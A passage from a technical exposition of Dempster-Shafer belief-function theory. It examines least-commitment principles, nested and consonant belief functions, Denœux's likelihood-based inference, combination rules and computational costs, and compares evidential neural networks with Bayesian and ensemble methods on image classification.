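Dubois and colleagues prove a second theorem, which compares belief functions by commonality. The commonality Q(A) is the total mass on sets that contain A. They motivate this comparison by treating the mass on the whole frame as a rough measure of ignorance. If someone learns that A is true and conditions by Dempster's rule, the mass on the whole of A, before rescaling, is Q(A). Q(A) therefore roughly measures how ignorant the person would still be after learning A. Denœux (2014), in *Likelihood-based belief function*, adds that Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities, so a belief function with commonalities close to 1 has little effect on any other it is combined with.

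The theorem is that, among isopignistic belief functions, the nested one has the highest commonality for every set. The printed proof shows only that none of the others is less committed than the nested one. It doesn't rule out functions that can't be compared with the nested one, though a short additional argument does.

Phil's plausibility is the total mass of the sets that contain him, and the betting formula divides that mass among Tom, Phil and Mary. Any set that contains both Phil and Mary adds the same amount to both their probabilities, so Mary gets at most 0.2 from such sets, the smaller of the two probabilities. Tom likewise gets at most 0.3 from sets that contain Phil, and Phil himself gets 0.3. So Phil's plausibility is at most 0.8, whatever the detective's masses are. The nested function reaches the corresponding limit for every suspect. The commonality of a set of two or more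 suspects can't exceed the plausibility of its least plausible member, and the two are equal when the focal sets are nested, so the nested function also has the highest commonality for every such set.

### Where plausibility gives no answer

Smets usually compares belief functions by the plausibility they give to every event, and by that standard the nested function need not be the least committed. In the example of the two witnesses, exactly one of whom was reliable, the belief function puts mass 0.5 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.5 on {Tom, Mary}. The betting probabilities are 0.5 for Tom and 0.25 each for Phil and Mary, and the recipe gives a nested function with mass 0.25 on {Tom} and 0.75 on Ω.

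| | Two witnesses, one reliable | Nested function |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Tom did it | 0 | 0.25 |
| Plausibility of Phil | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Plausibility of Mary | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Plausibility of "Phil or Mary" | 1 | 0.75 |

The nested function makes each of the other suspects more plausible, but it makes Tom's innocence less plausible. So neither function is less committed than the other by plausibility. Specialisation is a stricter criterion, so neither is less committed by specialisation either.

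No isopignistic function in this example is least committed by plausibility. Such a function would have to give each individual suspect at least as much plausibility as the nested function does, so its expected size would be at least as large. Only the nested function has an expected size that large, and it gives "Phil or Mary" too little plausibility. Osswald defines the least committed isopignistic function as the one with the highest plausibility for every event, and then builds the nested function. The algorithm is correct for commonality and for expected size, but no isopignistic function satisfies the definition in this example.

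The problem also arises with ordinary independent testimony. After the neighbour said that the killer was left-handed, the investigator's masses were 0.42 on {Tom}, 0.28 on {Phil, Tom}, 0.18 on {Tom, Mary} and 0.12 on Ω. Someone who knew only the resulting pignistic probabilities, 0.69 for Tom, 0.18 for Phil and 0.13 for Mary, would reconstruct masses of 0.51 on {Tom}, 0.10 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.39 on Ω. Their belief in Tom's guilt would be 0.51, while the investigator's is only 0.42. This is a serious failure for a principle meant to prevent unsupported belief. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that only the commonality ordering gives a unique answer, and they offer expected size as a further reason for accepting it. But expected size is a sum of single-outcome plausibilities, so it doesn't reflect the nested function's increase in belief in Tom's guilt.

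### Nested sets from fixed plausibilities

Knowing the plausibility of each single outcome, instead of prices, also leads to nested sets if the highest plausibility is 1. The commonality of any set is at most the plausibility of its least plausible member. The consonant belief function reaches that limit for every set, so it is the least committed by commonality. Expected size can't be used to single it out, because every belief function with those plausibilities has the same expected size.

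Denœux uses this result to justify Shafer's method of statistical inference, which sets the plausibility of each hypothesis to its likelihood divided by the largest likelihood. Shafer's book gave no formal justification for the method. Denœux derives it from three requirements:

- The belief function depends on the data only through the likelihoods.
- If someone has a prior, combining it with the belief function by Dempster's rule gives the Bayesian posterior.
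- Among the belief functions that satisfy these conditions, the person adopts the least committed.

Dempster's rule multiplies a prior by the plausibilities of the single hypotheses, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by their likelihoods. The second requirement is that both rules give the same posterior, so the plausibilities must be proportional to the likelihoods. The belief function that is least committed by commonality has the largest plausibilities in that proportion, so the highest is 1. It is the consonant belief function with those plausibilities, which means its focal sets are nested.

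For example, suppose a coin with an unknown chance of heads lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses. The likelihood is largest for a chance of 0.75. A chance of 0.5 has plausibility

0.5²⁰ / (0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵) ≈ 0.073,

and smaller chances are even less plausible. The belief that the coin favours heads is therefore 1 − 0.073 = 0.927. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the chance gives this a probability of 0.987. As Denœux points out, the calculation is close to ordinary statistical practice, because the plausibility of a hypothesis is the likelihood ratio that statisticians already use to test it.

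Walley and Serafín Moral objected that these plausibilities can lead to a sure loss if someone uses them as betting prices. For example, suppose a laboratory test names one of the three suspects. It names the killer with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. If it names Tom, the plausibilities are 1 for Tom and 1/3 for Phil and Mary, so belief in Tom's guilt is 2/3. Whoever the test names, the investigator will believe the result to degree 2/3, despite knowing that the test is right only 60% of the time. With 101 suspects, and the remaining 0.4 spread evenly over the innocent ones, the belief would be 0.993.

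Denœux replies that sure loss is irrelevant because the plausibilities are not meant to be betting prices, but Smets's theory turns beliefs into prices. With three suspects, BetP gives the named suspect 2/3 + 1/9 ≈ 0.78, and someone who buys tickets at that price loses money on average whoever the killer is. Even someone who never bets should hesitate to trust a test more than its known reliability allows. A uniform prior would lower the figure to 0.6, as the second requirement guarantees, but the method was supposed to work without a prior. Cuzzolin notes that Moral has also criticised the axioms behind the method.

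### Combining nested belief functions

Dempster's rule does not preserve nesting. The testimony that the killer was a man and the testimony that the killer was left-handed each give a consonant belief function, but combining them puts mass on both {Phil, Tom} and {Tom, Mary}, neither of which contains the other. If nested belief functions are the right way to represent bets or likelihoods, one might expect the combination of two to be nested as well.

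With likelihoods, this was Shafer's own reason for giving up the method. Seidenfeld's bent coin, which lands heads with a chance of either 0.9 or 0.3, showed the conflict. One head and one tail gave the 0.3 hypothesis a belief of 4/7 when assessed together, but 6/9 when assessed separately and combined by Dempster's rule. Denœux suggests that the fault may lie with Dempster's rule, and points to a rule from possibility theory that multiplies the plausibilities of the single hypotheses and rescales them so that the highest is 1:

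| | Chance 0.9 | Chance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| After a head | 1 | 1/3 |
| After a tail | 1/7 | 1 |
| Product | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| Rescaled | 3/7 | 1 |

The belief in the 0.3 hypothesis is then 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, whether the tosses are assessed together or separately. This solves the problem for independent observations, but it requires two combination rules, and Denœux concedes that nobody has convincingly explained why likelihoods need a different one.

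Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, puts both rules into one theory by allowing focal sets to be fuzzy, so an outcome can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. A likelihood function then becomes a single fuzzy focal set with mass 1, instead of a nested family of ordinary sets with separate masses. Both representations give each single hypothesis the same plausibility, but they combine differently. With the fuzzy set, independent likelihoods multiply, as statistics requires, and combining a prior with a likelihood still gives the Bayesian posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification in Logistic Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets and Belief Functions* applies the approach to binomial and multinomial regression. The change is an improvement, but it also implies that the nested masses never represented the likelihoods adequately, since Dempster's rule gives the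 wrong answer when applied to them.

Dubois and colleagues combine two people's bets without Dempster's rule, because the rule requires distinct evidence and betting prices don't show whether the evidence is distinct. They consider only the belief functions that can be obtained from each person's nested masses by moving mass to subsets, and choose the least committed. Its focal sets are again nested, and it is the belief function that possibility theory's minimum rule gives.

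The theorem is stated for specialisation, but its proof compares commonalities, and the claim is false for specialisation. In the fog example, the minimum rule gives 0.6 on {Tom}, 0.1 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on Ω. Moving mass to subsets can also turn each testimony into 0.3 on {Tom}, 0.4 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on {Tom, Mary}. But the minimum rule's result can't be turned into these masses in the same way, because it already has 0.6 on {Tom} and none of that can move to a larger set. So the minimum rule is the cautious choice when commitment is compared by commonality, but not in general.

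### Uniform prices and several betting frames

The inverse transformation gives the same result for ignorance and for knowledge of equal chances. If someone prices each face of a die at 1/6, it puts all the mass on the set of six faces, even if the person has tested the die and knows it is fair. Dubois and colleagues accept that uniform prices are compatible with both states of mind, and choose ignorance because it presupposes less. In *A definition of subjective possibility*, a later version of the work, they call the result the least biased representation compatible with the bets. That seems too strong, because representing the tester's beliefs this way discards the test result.

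They use the opposite principle when probabilities come from many repeated observations instead of from bets, and look for the most informative possibility distribution whose credal set contains the observed probabilities. For frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this principle gives plausibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, compared with 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for the same numbers interpreted as prices. But it can't represent a fair die either, because a consonant belief function, whose focal sets are nested, has to be vacuous if it treats all six faces alike.

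More questions can recover some of what was lost, because betting probabilities depend on the betting frame. If the only options are "six" and "not six", someone who knows nothing about the die will price "six" at 1/2, while someone who knows it is fair will still price it at 1/6. In general, when the only options are A and not-A, BetP is halfway between belief and plausibility:

BetP(A) = (Bel(A) + Pl(A)) / 2.

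Changing the frame also separates the two belief functions that plausibility couldn't rank. When Tom, Phil and Mary are separate options, both functions give Tom a pignistic probability of 0.5. When the options are only "Tom" and "not Tom", the function from the two witnesses still gives 0.5, but the nested function gives (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625. Suppose the bettor answers 0.5 in both frames. Of the belief functions that fit both answers, the one from the two witnesses has the largest expected size. Its masses are 0.5 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.5 on {Tom, Mary}, and these sets are not nested. So least commitment produces nested sets here only because the bettor answered questions about a single frame.

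Grouping the options doesn't always reveal the masses. Compare a killer chosen by a fair lottery, with mass 1/3 on each suspect, and evidence that puts mass 1/3 on each pair of suspects. In both cases, each suspect has a price of 1/3, whether the other two are separate options or grouped together. To tell the cases apart, one has to split an option. If there are separate tickets for two possible motives of Mary's, and no evidence bears on the motive, the lottery still gives her 1/3 in total. With the masses on pairs, the two pairs that include Mary have a combined mass of 2/3, and she accounts for two of the three options in each, so her total is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

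A person who actually trades at the prices they give for two different frames can face a certain loss, so the method works best if they only state prices for hypothetical bets. But this removes part of the reason for using bets to measure belief, because a careless answer no longer puts the person's money at risk.

### After Tom is cleared

As long as nothing new happens, it makes no difference to your bets whether you adopt the detective's probabilities or the nested belief function, because both give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The choice matters when you learn something. Suppose an alibi clears Tom. The 0.2 on {Tom} falls on the empty set, the 0.2 on {Phil, Tom} moves to {Phil}, and the 0.6 on Ω moves to {Phil, Mary}. After rescaling, the masses are 0.25 on {Phil} and 0.75 on {Phil, Mary}, so

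BetP(Phil) = 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625 and BetP(Mary) = 0.375.

Bayes' rule gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.4.

The detective's own new prices depend on which masses she really had. For the first three rows of the opening table, conditioning by Dempster's rule and then applying BetP gives Phil exactly 0.6, the same as Bayes' rule. Only the nested function gives 0.625. Other masses that fit her original prices lead much further away:

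| Masses behind the prices 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Phil, after Tom's alibi | Mary, after Tom's alibi |
|---|---|---|
| {Tom} 0.3, {Phil} 0.3, {Tom, Mary} 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| {Tom} 0.5, {Phil} 0.3, {Mary} 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| {Tom} 0.2, {Phil, Tom} 0.2, Ω 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| {Tom} 0.2, {Mary} 0.2, {Phil, Tom} 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The outer rows are the extremes, so her prices before the alibi don't settle which of the two remaining suspects she would now consider more likely. The nested function is a cautious guess about what she believed, but it still gives one definite answer about what to bet next, and that answer isn't safer than the Bayesian one. If you can ask her another question, the most useful one is probably what price she would set for Phil once Tom was cleared.

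### Quantities that vary continuously

Smets extended the recipe to quantities such as lengths or temperatures, for which betting probabilities form a density curve. Fiche, Cexus and colleagues (2015), in *Features modeling with an α-stable distribution*, use this version to classify types of sea floor from sonar echoes. If the curve has a single peak, the focal sets are intervals around the peak, each with the same density at both ends. The mass density for the interval from x to y is

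(y − x) × (the steepness of the curve at y).

This corresponds to i × (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁), where the length of the interval replaces the number of outcomes and the steepness replaces the drop in probability.

For a standard normal curve, the interval from −y to y has mass density 2y²φ(y), where φ(y) is the height of the curve at y. The betting probability that the quantity lies between −1.96 and 1.96 is 0.95, but adding up the masses of the intervals inside that range gives a belief of about 0.72. If the curve instead summarises many observations, the method that keeps as much information as possible gives a belief of 0.95 for that range, and its nested intervals correspond to the confidence intervals at every level.

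When a curve has several peaks, the outcomes above a given density may form two or more separate intervals, but Smets's continuous theory allows masses only on single intervals. Fiche and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the curve for each feature of the echo has only one peak.

### Splitting a belief function into prices and commitment

*Isopignistic Canonical Decomposition via Belief Evolution Network* (Zhou, Zhan and Deng, 2024) uses the nested function as a reference point instead of adopting it as somebody's belief. The paper splits any belief function into two parts, called propensity and commitment. Propensity is the contour function of the nested solution, which contains the same information as the betting probabilities. Commitment specifies how to get from the nested masses to the actual ones without changing any betting probability.

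The method moves mass only between a set and the subsets that have one member fewer. If a set of k outcomes gives equal amounts of mass to all k such subsets, every outcome keeps its betting probability. The same holds for a move in the opposite direction. For the detective's prices, one can get from the nested masses to 0.6 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.4 on {Tom, Mary} as follows:

1. Move the 0.6 on Ω to the three pairs, 0.2 to each.
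2. Move the 0.2 on {Phil, Mary} to the two individuals, 0.1 to each.
3. Move 0.1 from Tom and 0.1 from Phil up to {Phil, Tom}.
4. Move 0.1 from Tom and 0.1 from Mary up to {Tom, Mary}.

The commitment part consists of the amounts moved: 0.6 for Ω, 0.2 for {Phil, Mary} and −0.2 for each of the other pairs. A minus sign means the mass moved upward. The belief function is nested if nothing moves, and it is an ordinary probability function if all the mass moves down to single outcomes.

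Zhou and colleagues use these amounts to define an index of commitment that runs from 0 for nested functions to 1 for probability functions. Each unit of mass moved down one level reduces the expected size by 1, so the index is a rescaled expected size. In the example it is (2.4 − 2.0) / (2.4 − 1) ≈ 0.29. The index therefore has the same limitations as expected size. It is 0 for the nested function, even though that function assigns belief 0.2 to Tom's guilt, and 0.29 for a function that assigns no belief to his guilt.

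The decomposition also leads to new combination rules, which combine the two parts separately and then rebuild the masses. In the 2024 version, the result for three or more sources can depend on the order in which they are combined. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) removes this dependence. If the user takes the minimum for both parts, a belief function stays the same when combined with itself or with a vacuous report. No rule that works on Denœux's weights one set at a time can have both properties. The new rule also applies to ordinary probabilities, for which the cautious rule is undefined because it needs some mass on the whole frame.

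One of the paper's examples combines probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 with probabilities of 0.10, 0.65 and 0.25:

| Rule | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| New framework, minimum, rescaled | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| New framework, product, rescaled | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' rule here if the sources are independent and both started from a uniform prior. Taking the minimum reverses the order of outcomes 1 and 3, which may be reasonable if the sources overlap. Multiplying within the new framework is meant for independent sources, but it doesn't give the Bayesian answer either, because it multiplies the plausibilities from the nested functions instead of the probabilities.

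The paper tests the framework on five classification tasks built from data on wines, handwritten digits and breast cancer. Several classifiers each use part of the data, and a rule combines their outputs. Versions of the new rule with an adjustable parameter reached an average accuracy of about 91.9%, compared with 91.6% for the minimum and 90.7% for Dempster's unnormalised rule. Simple majority voting did best on one of the five tasks. Every classifier produced ordinary probabilities, with no mass on sets of two or more classes, so the commitment part of the framework had no effect. The results support the new way of pooling probabilities, but they don't show whether separating prices from commitment helps when the evidence supports sets of outcomes.

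## Obtaining masses, the cost of computing, and results in use

The investigator got the masses 0.7 and 0.6 by judging the reliability of two witnesses, and with three suspects the calculations fit on a page. Someone using belief functions in a hospital or a factory has to obtain the masses, combine them in a reasonable time, and show that the results are at least as good as those of a Bayesian analysis.

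### Masses from the reliability of a source

Burrus and Lesage (2003), in *Theory of Evidence*, adapt an example from Smets in which a laboratory tests a patient for cancer. In 80% of cases, the test works and its result is correct. In the other 20%, the position of the cells biases the test, and the result is unrelated to the disease. A positive result therefore assigns mass 0.8 to "cancer" and 0.2 to the whole frame.

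A Bayesian needs two more numbers: the probability p that the patient had cancer before the test, and the probability q that a biased test reports cancer. Then

P(cancer | report) = p(0.8 + 0.2q) / (0.8p + 0.2q).

Burrus and Lesage object that someone who can't measure p and q has to invent them, and that the answer will only reflect the inventions. The answer certainly depends on them:

| p | q | P(cancer given the report) |
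|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 |

But this looks like a reason to find out p rather than leave it out. If 1% of the patients have cancer, most reports of cancer come from biased tests, and a doctor who believes each report to degree 0.8 will be wrong about most of the patients reported to have cancer. A user of belief functions who knows this rate can combine it with the masses by Dempster's rule, which gives 0.05, as in the last row. The masses are a reasonable description of the test, but they mislead someone who has even a rough idea of how common the disease is and still treats them as a conclusion about the patient.

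Reliabilities can also come from data. Smets (2013), in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, describes a system by Justin Picard for finding relevant documents. Picard fitted a curve to search results, which gives the top-ranked document a 0.75 probability of counting as relevant on the strength of its rank alone, and the tenth-ranked document a probability of 0.01. He also estimated that a citation from a relevant document establishes relevance with probability 0.26. If the top document cites the tenth, belief that the tenth is relevant rises to

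1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.75 × 0.26) ≈ 0.21.

Every number here is an ordinary estimated probability that an argument works, rather than that a document is relevant. Pearl interprets belief functions in general this way.

### Masses from partly labelled cases

Some data come as sets from the start. Smets imagines a clinician who sorted 300 patients into forms A and B of a disease. Researchers then discovered a third form, C, and the clinician sorted the next 200 patients into all three. Nobody can re-examine the first 300, so a patient recorded as A may have had either A or C, and one recorded as B may have had either B or C.

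Denœux proposed a classifier for such data in 1995. It treats each past case as evidence about the new one. If a past case has the label {A, C}, the classifier puts some mass on {A, C} and the rest on the whole frame. The more closely the past case resembles the new one, the more mass goes on {A, C}. The classifier then combines the mass functions from all the past cases with Dempster's rule and picks the class with the highest BetP.

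Suppose only two old patients resemble the new one. The first contributes a mass of 0.8 on {A, C} and the second a mass of 0.5 on {B, C}. The combined masses are 0.4 on {C}, 0.4 on {A, C}, 0.1 on {B, C} and 0.1 on the frame, so BetP is about 0.68 for C, 0.23 for A and 0.08 for B. The classifier chooses C although no doctor diagnosed it in either patient. A Bayesian would want to know how common C is. If it is very rare, the two old patients probably had A and B, and the new patient probably has one of those.

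Smets reports tests by Y. De Smet on artificial data. The belief-function classifier saw only the partial labels, while linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method and the optimal one for these data, saw the true classes. The average percentages of correct answers over five runs were:

| Data | Belief functions, partial labels | Discriminant analysis, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three classes, every case labelled with two | 92.2 | 93.2 |
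| Three classes in a line, only the middle one ambiguous | 92.6 | 95.4 |
| Five classes, each wrong label added on a coin toss | 83.2 | 86.8 |

It is impressive that the classifier lost so little accuracy with such poor labels. Its results with complete labels were more ordinary. Smets says that it did as well as three established methods on six sets of real data, some with added noise, but in his figures it ranks last on three of them and first on none. It beat linear discriminant analysis by 73% to 51% on data where the classes had different spreads. The linear method assumes equal spreads, so this comparison shows the effect of a false assumption, which a more flexible probabilistic method could also avoid.

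The most useful comparison, with a probabilistic method that also uses partial labels, is missing. Such a method is possible because the likelihood of a case labelled {A, C} is the sum of its likelihoods under A and under C, each weighted by how common the class is. Smets lists this kind of approach, objects that it is slow and needs careful tuning, and admits that nobody had yet made thorough comparisons with other methods.

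### Masses from an ordinary classifier

Many programs that output probabilities can also supply masses. Logistic regression, for example, adds up a contribution from each feature of a case and converts the total into a probability. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, treats each contribution as a separate piece of evidence. With two classes, a positive contribution w puts mass 1 − e^(−w) on class 1 and the rest on the frame. A negative contribution supports class 2 in the same way. If the positive contributions add up to w⁺ and the negative ones, with their signs removed, to w⁻, Dempster's rule followed by the plausibility transformation gives

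P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(w⁻ − w⁺)).

This is the probability that logistic regression calculates. The same construction works for the last layer of an ordinary neural network, so the masses are available without new training.

The masses can differ between cases that have the same probability. If no feature favours either class, w⁺ and w⁻ are 0, the probability is 0.5, and all the mass is on the frame. If strong evidence supports both classes equally, say w⁺ = w⁻ = 3, the probability is again 0.5, but each class has mass 0.49 and the frame has 0.03.

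Denœux acknowledges that each contribution includes a constant and that the data determine only the sum of these constants. Adding 3 to one feature's constant and subtracting 3 from another's changes none of the predicted probabilities, but it turns a case with no evidence into one with strongly conflicting evidence. Training therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Somebody has to choose the constants by a further principle, such as least commitment, and the reliability of the distinction between ignorance and conflict depends on that choice.

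### Why combining masses can be hard

A frame of n outcomes has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each may need a mass. That means up to 1,023 masses for 10 outcomes and up to 1,048,575 for 20. A Bayesian needs n − 1 probabilities, or 9 and 19 in these two cases, because the last one follows from the others.

If two mass functions both give mass to every subset of a 20-member frame, combining them by Dempster's rule takes about 1.1 trillion intersections. Kennes and Smets (2013), in *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform*, found a much faster method that uses the fact that commonalities multiply. To turn masses into commonalities, it takes each outcome x in turn and adds the current value of A ∪ {x} to the value of every set A that lacks x. After the last outcome, each set's value is its commonality. With 20 outcomes, this takes about 10.5 million additions. Converting both mass functions,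 multiplying, and converting back takes roughly 33 million steps.

The fast method still visits every subset, even if only a few have mass. *Structuring Bodies of Evidence* (2013) makes this criticism and reports Shafer's view that exponential complexity seems intrinsic to Dempster's rule. When two witnesses each give mass to one set and to the frame, forming the four intersections directly is much better.

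Both methods may be impractical when there are many witnesses and suspects. Orponen proved in 1990 that combining evidence by Dempster's rule is #P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, and nobody knows a fast general method for these problems. *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) cites a proof by Pinto Prieto and de Haan that the problem is still this hard even if each piece of evidence supports a single set, as every testimony in the murder case does.

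Suppose k witnesses are each reliable with probability 1/2, and each clears some of the suspects but never Tom. To compute the belief that Tom is guilty, one counts the groups of witnesses who together clear everyone else and divides by 2ᵏ. With 40 witnesses, there are about a trillion groups to check. If the frame is small, one can avoid checking them all by storing a commonality for each subset of suspects and multiplying in the testimonies one at a time. The problem is serious only when there are many suspects and many witnesses.

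A Bayesian with a prior over n hypotheses and independent testimonies needs only n multiplications per witness. But exact Bayesian calculation also becomes #P-hard with many variables that depend on each other in complicated ways, so belief functions are at a computational disadvantage mainly in problems that are easy for a Bayesian.

### Keeping the number of focal sets down

Merging suspects whom the evidence never distinguishes reduces the computation. If all the testimony about 20 suspects concerns sex and handedness, there are only four kinds of suspect, and so 15 non-empty sets of kinds instead of more than a million sets of suspects. *Propagation of Belief Functions* (2013) describes this saving for any evidence that bears only on a partition, a division of the frame into groups that don't overlap. The analyst can calculate with the groups but should return to the individuals before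 calculating BetP, because changing the betting frame will alter the answer.

Another way is to store only the sets that have mass, called focal sets. Osswald puts the computation for combining two mass functions at roughly n times the product of their numbers of focal sets. This is little computation at first, but each further witness who supports a single set can double the number of focal sets, so ten witnesses can produce 1,024. *Implementing general belief function framework with a practical codification for low complexity* (2008) adds that combination never reduces the number of focal sets if both mass functions give some mass to the whole frame, as they do whenever the sources are fallible.

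Requiring the focal sets to be nested reduces storage and computation the most. A belief function with nested focal sets, called consonant, needs only 20 plausibilities for 20 outcomes, and possibility theory's minimum rule combines two such functions with 20 comparisons. But Dempster's rule usually produces focal sets that are not nested, so keeping this saving through several combinations requires a different rule or an approximation of the result.

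If the user needs only the plausibilities of single outcomes, Dempster's rule multiplies them directly, which takes the same amount of computation as Bayesian updating. *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar shortcut to train a classifier on a quantum computer. The classifier has one quantum bit for each of the n classes, so its 2ⁿ joint states can represent every set of classes, but the training uses only the n single-class plausibilities. These generally don't determine the masses needed to compute BetP.

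The remaining option is to approximate by dropping small masses or merging similar focal sets. Afifi shows that the most faithful approximation can lead to a poor decision. In one example with three focal sets, a traveller chooses between two routes with expected costs of 1.8 and 3.2. Merging the two most similar sets changes the costs to 3.6 and 3.2, so the traveller takes the worse route. Either of the other two mergers would have preserved the right choice.

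Afifi then reduced the focal sets to two in 2,500 small random problems. Choosing the closest approximation by a standard distance changed the decision in 13.6% of them, and a method designed to protect the decision changed it in 2.5%. But that method first solves the original problem, so its result shows what is possible more than what a user trying to save time would get. When the program had to compress the masses at each step, before it had found the best route, the corresponding figures were 13.8% and 11.1%.

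### Counting faults from the conflict

Smets also describes an application by Johan Schubert that uses the mass on the empty set. In a simplified version, four sensors report on a broken machine. The first two point to component 1, with masses of 0.7 and 0.8, and the other two point to component 2, with masses of 0.6 and 0.9. If only one component is broken, all four reports concern the same fault, and combining them puts 0.90 on the empty set. If two are broken, the analyst can divide the sensors into two groups and add up the conflict within each:

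| First group | Second group | Total conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1.14 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 0 |

The last grouping removes the conflict, which suggests two faults. The method is simple and becomes useful when there are too many reports to sort by eye. But conflict alone isn't enough to determine the number of faults, because giving every sensor its own fault would also remove it. Schubert's method therefore looks for a tolerable level of conflict. A Bayesian would include how often two components fail together. If that almost never happens, one fault and two bad sensors may be the better explanation. Smets says that other measures of disagreement could also group the reports, and that he knows of no comparison between them and conflict.

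### Tests on image classifiers

Recent machine-learning studies do make direct comparisons. In *Random-Set Neural Networks* (2023, published at ICLR 2025), Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues trained a network to output degrees of belief in sets of classes. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network gives a belief for each class and for 20 larger sets of easily confused classes. It then converts the beliefs to masses and picks the class with the highest BetP.

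The researchers compared it with two approximate Bayesian networks, an ensemble of five networks whose predictions are averaged, and an ordinary network, among others. All used the same basic architecture. The last column below concerns photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10. It gives the percentage of pairs, one familiar image and one house number, in which the network was more uncertain about the house number:

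| Method | Accuracy, 10 classes | Accuracy, 100 classes | Recognising unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief functions | 93.5 | 71.6 | 94.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 92.7 | 70.5 | 93.8 |
| Ordinary network | 92.1 | 65.5 | 93.1 |
| Bayesian, Laplace bridge | 90.0 | 59.9 | 88.1 |
| Bayesian, function-space | 80.3 | 53.3 | 80.6 |

Belief functions came first in every column, and a single belief-function network takes far less computation to run than the ensemble. The poor Bayesian results are less informative than they look, because the researchers gave all the methods the same training schedule instead of tuning each one. However, they tried different settings for their own method on CIFAR-10 and used the ones that scored best.

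In further experiments, the researchers used all the subsets of the ten classes instead of 20 chosen ones, and accuracy was 92.7%, only slightly above the ordinary network's 92.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the sets, which they did with the help of a second network already trained on the same classes. The gain did not depend on proper belief functions either. The best version only penalised negative masses during training, and accuracy fell to 92.5% when the researchers forced the masses to be valid. Predicting sets may help mainly by teaching the network which classes look alike. The uncertainty measure in the last column is also the entropy of BetP, an ordinary probability function, rather than the gap between belief and plausibility.

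*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* reports a less favourable comparison, also on CIFAR-10. Each network has three output units that act as separate sources, and either Yager's rule or Dempster's combines them. The study trained each method five times and tested it on seven kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Recognising unfamiliar images (%) |
|---|---|---|
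| Ensemble of five | 94.2 | 95.4 |
| Dempster's rule | 94.3 | 91.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (approximately Bayesian) | – | 88.5 |
| Ordinary output, "energy" score | 94.3 | 86.3 |
| Yager's rule | 94.3 | 86.0 |

The ordinary scores come from the same trained network as the Yager results, so their accuracy had to match. The ensemble was clearly best at recognising unfamiliar images, but it took about five times as much computation as one network. On a language task, the mass on the whole frame correlated with disagreement among human annotators (0.35), but the entropy of an ordinary network's probabilities correlated with it slightly more strongly (0.39). In the study, the network also learned how far to discount each source. When one source received badly corrupted data, the network still assigned it a reliability of 0.99995.

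These networks put mass only on single classes and on the whole frame, so they can't assign mass to "cat or dog". With such masses, the result can be the same as a Bayesian model's. Each source in the study collects evidence e for each class and E in total, and gives the class a mass of e / (E + W), leaving W / (E + W) on the frame. With ten classes, W = 10, and 30 units of evidence for "cat" and 10 for "dog", the masses are 0.6 on "cat", 0.2 on "dog" and 0.2 on the frame. BetP for "cat" includes a tenth of the frame's mass, so it is 0.6 + 0.02 = 0.62. Before the sources are combined, W acts as the strength of a uniform prior, so a Bayesian who starts with one imaginary observation of each class and treats the evidence as counts also gets (30 + 1) / 50 = 0.62.

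*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives a related family of networks from Bayesian principles and tests which parts matter. The basic version classified 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and scored 86.0 at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar. Adding a penalty derived from Bayesian inference and making the strengths of the evidence and the prior adjustable together raised these figures to 90.8% and 93.6. The penalty alone improved the house-number score but lowered accuracy to 86.8%. Letting the strength of the prior vary gave the largest single improvement in the house-number score, from 89.2 to 93.6.
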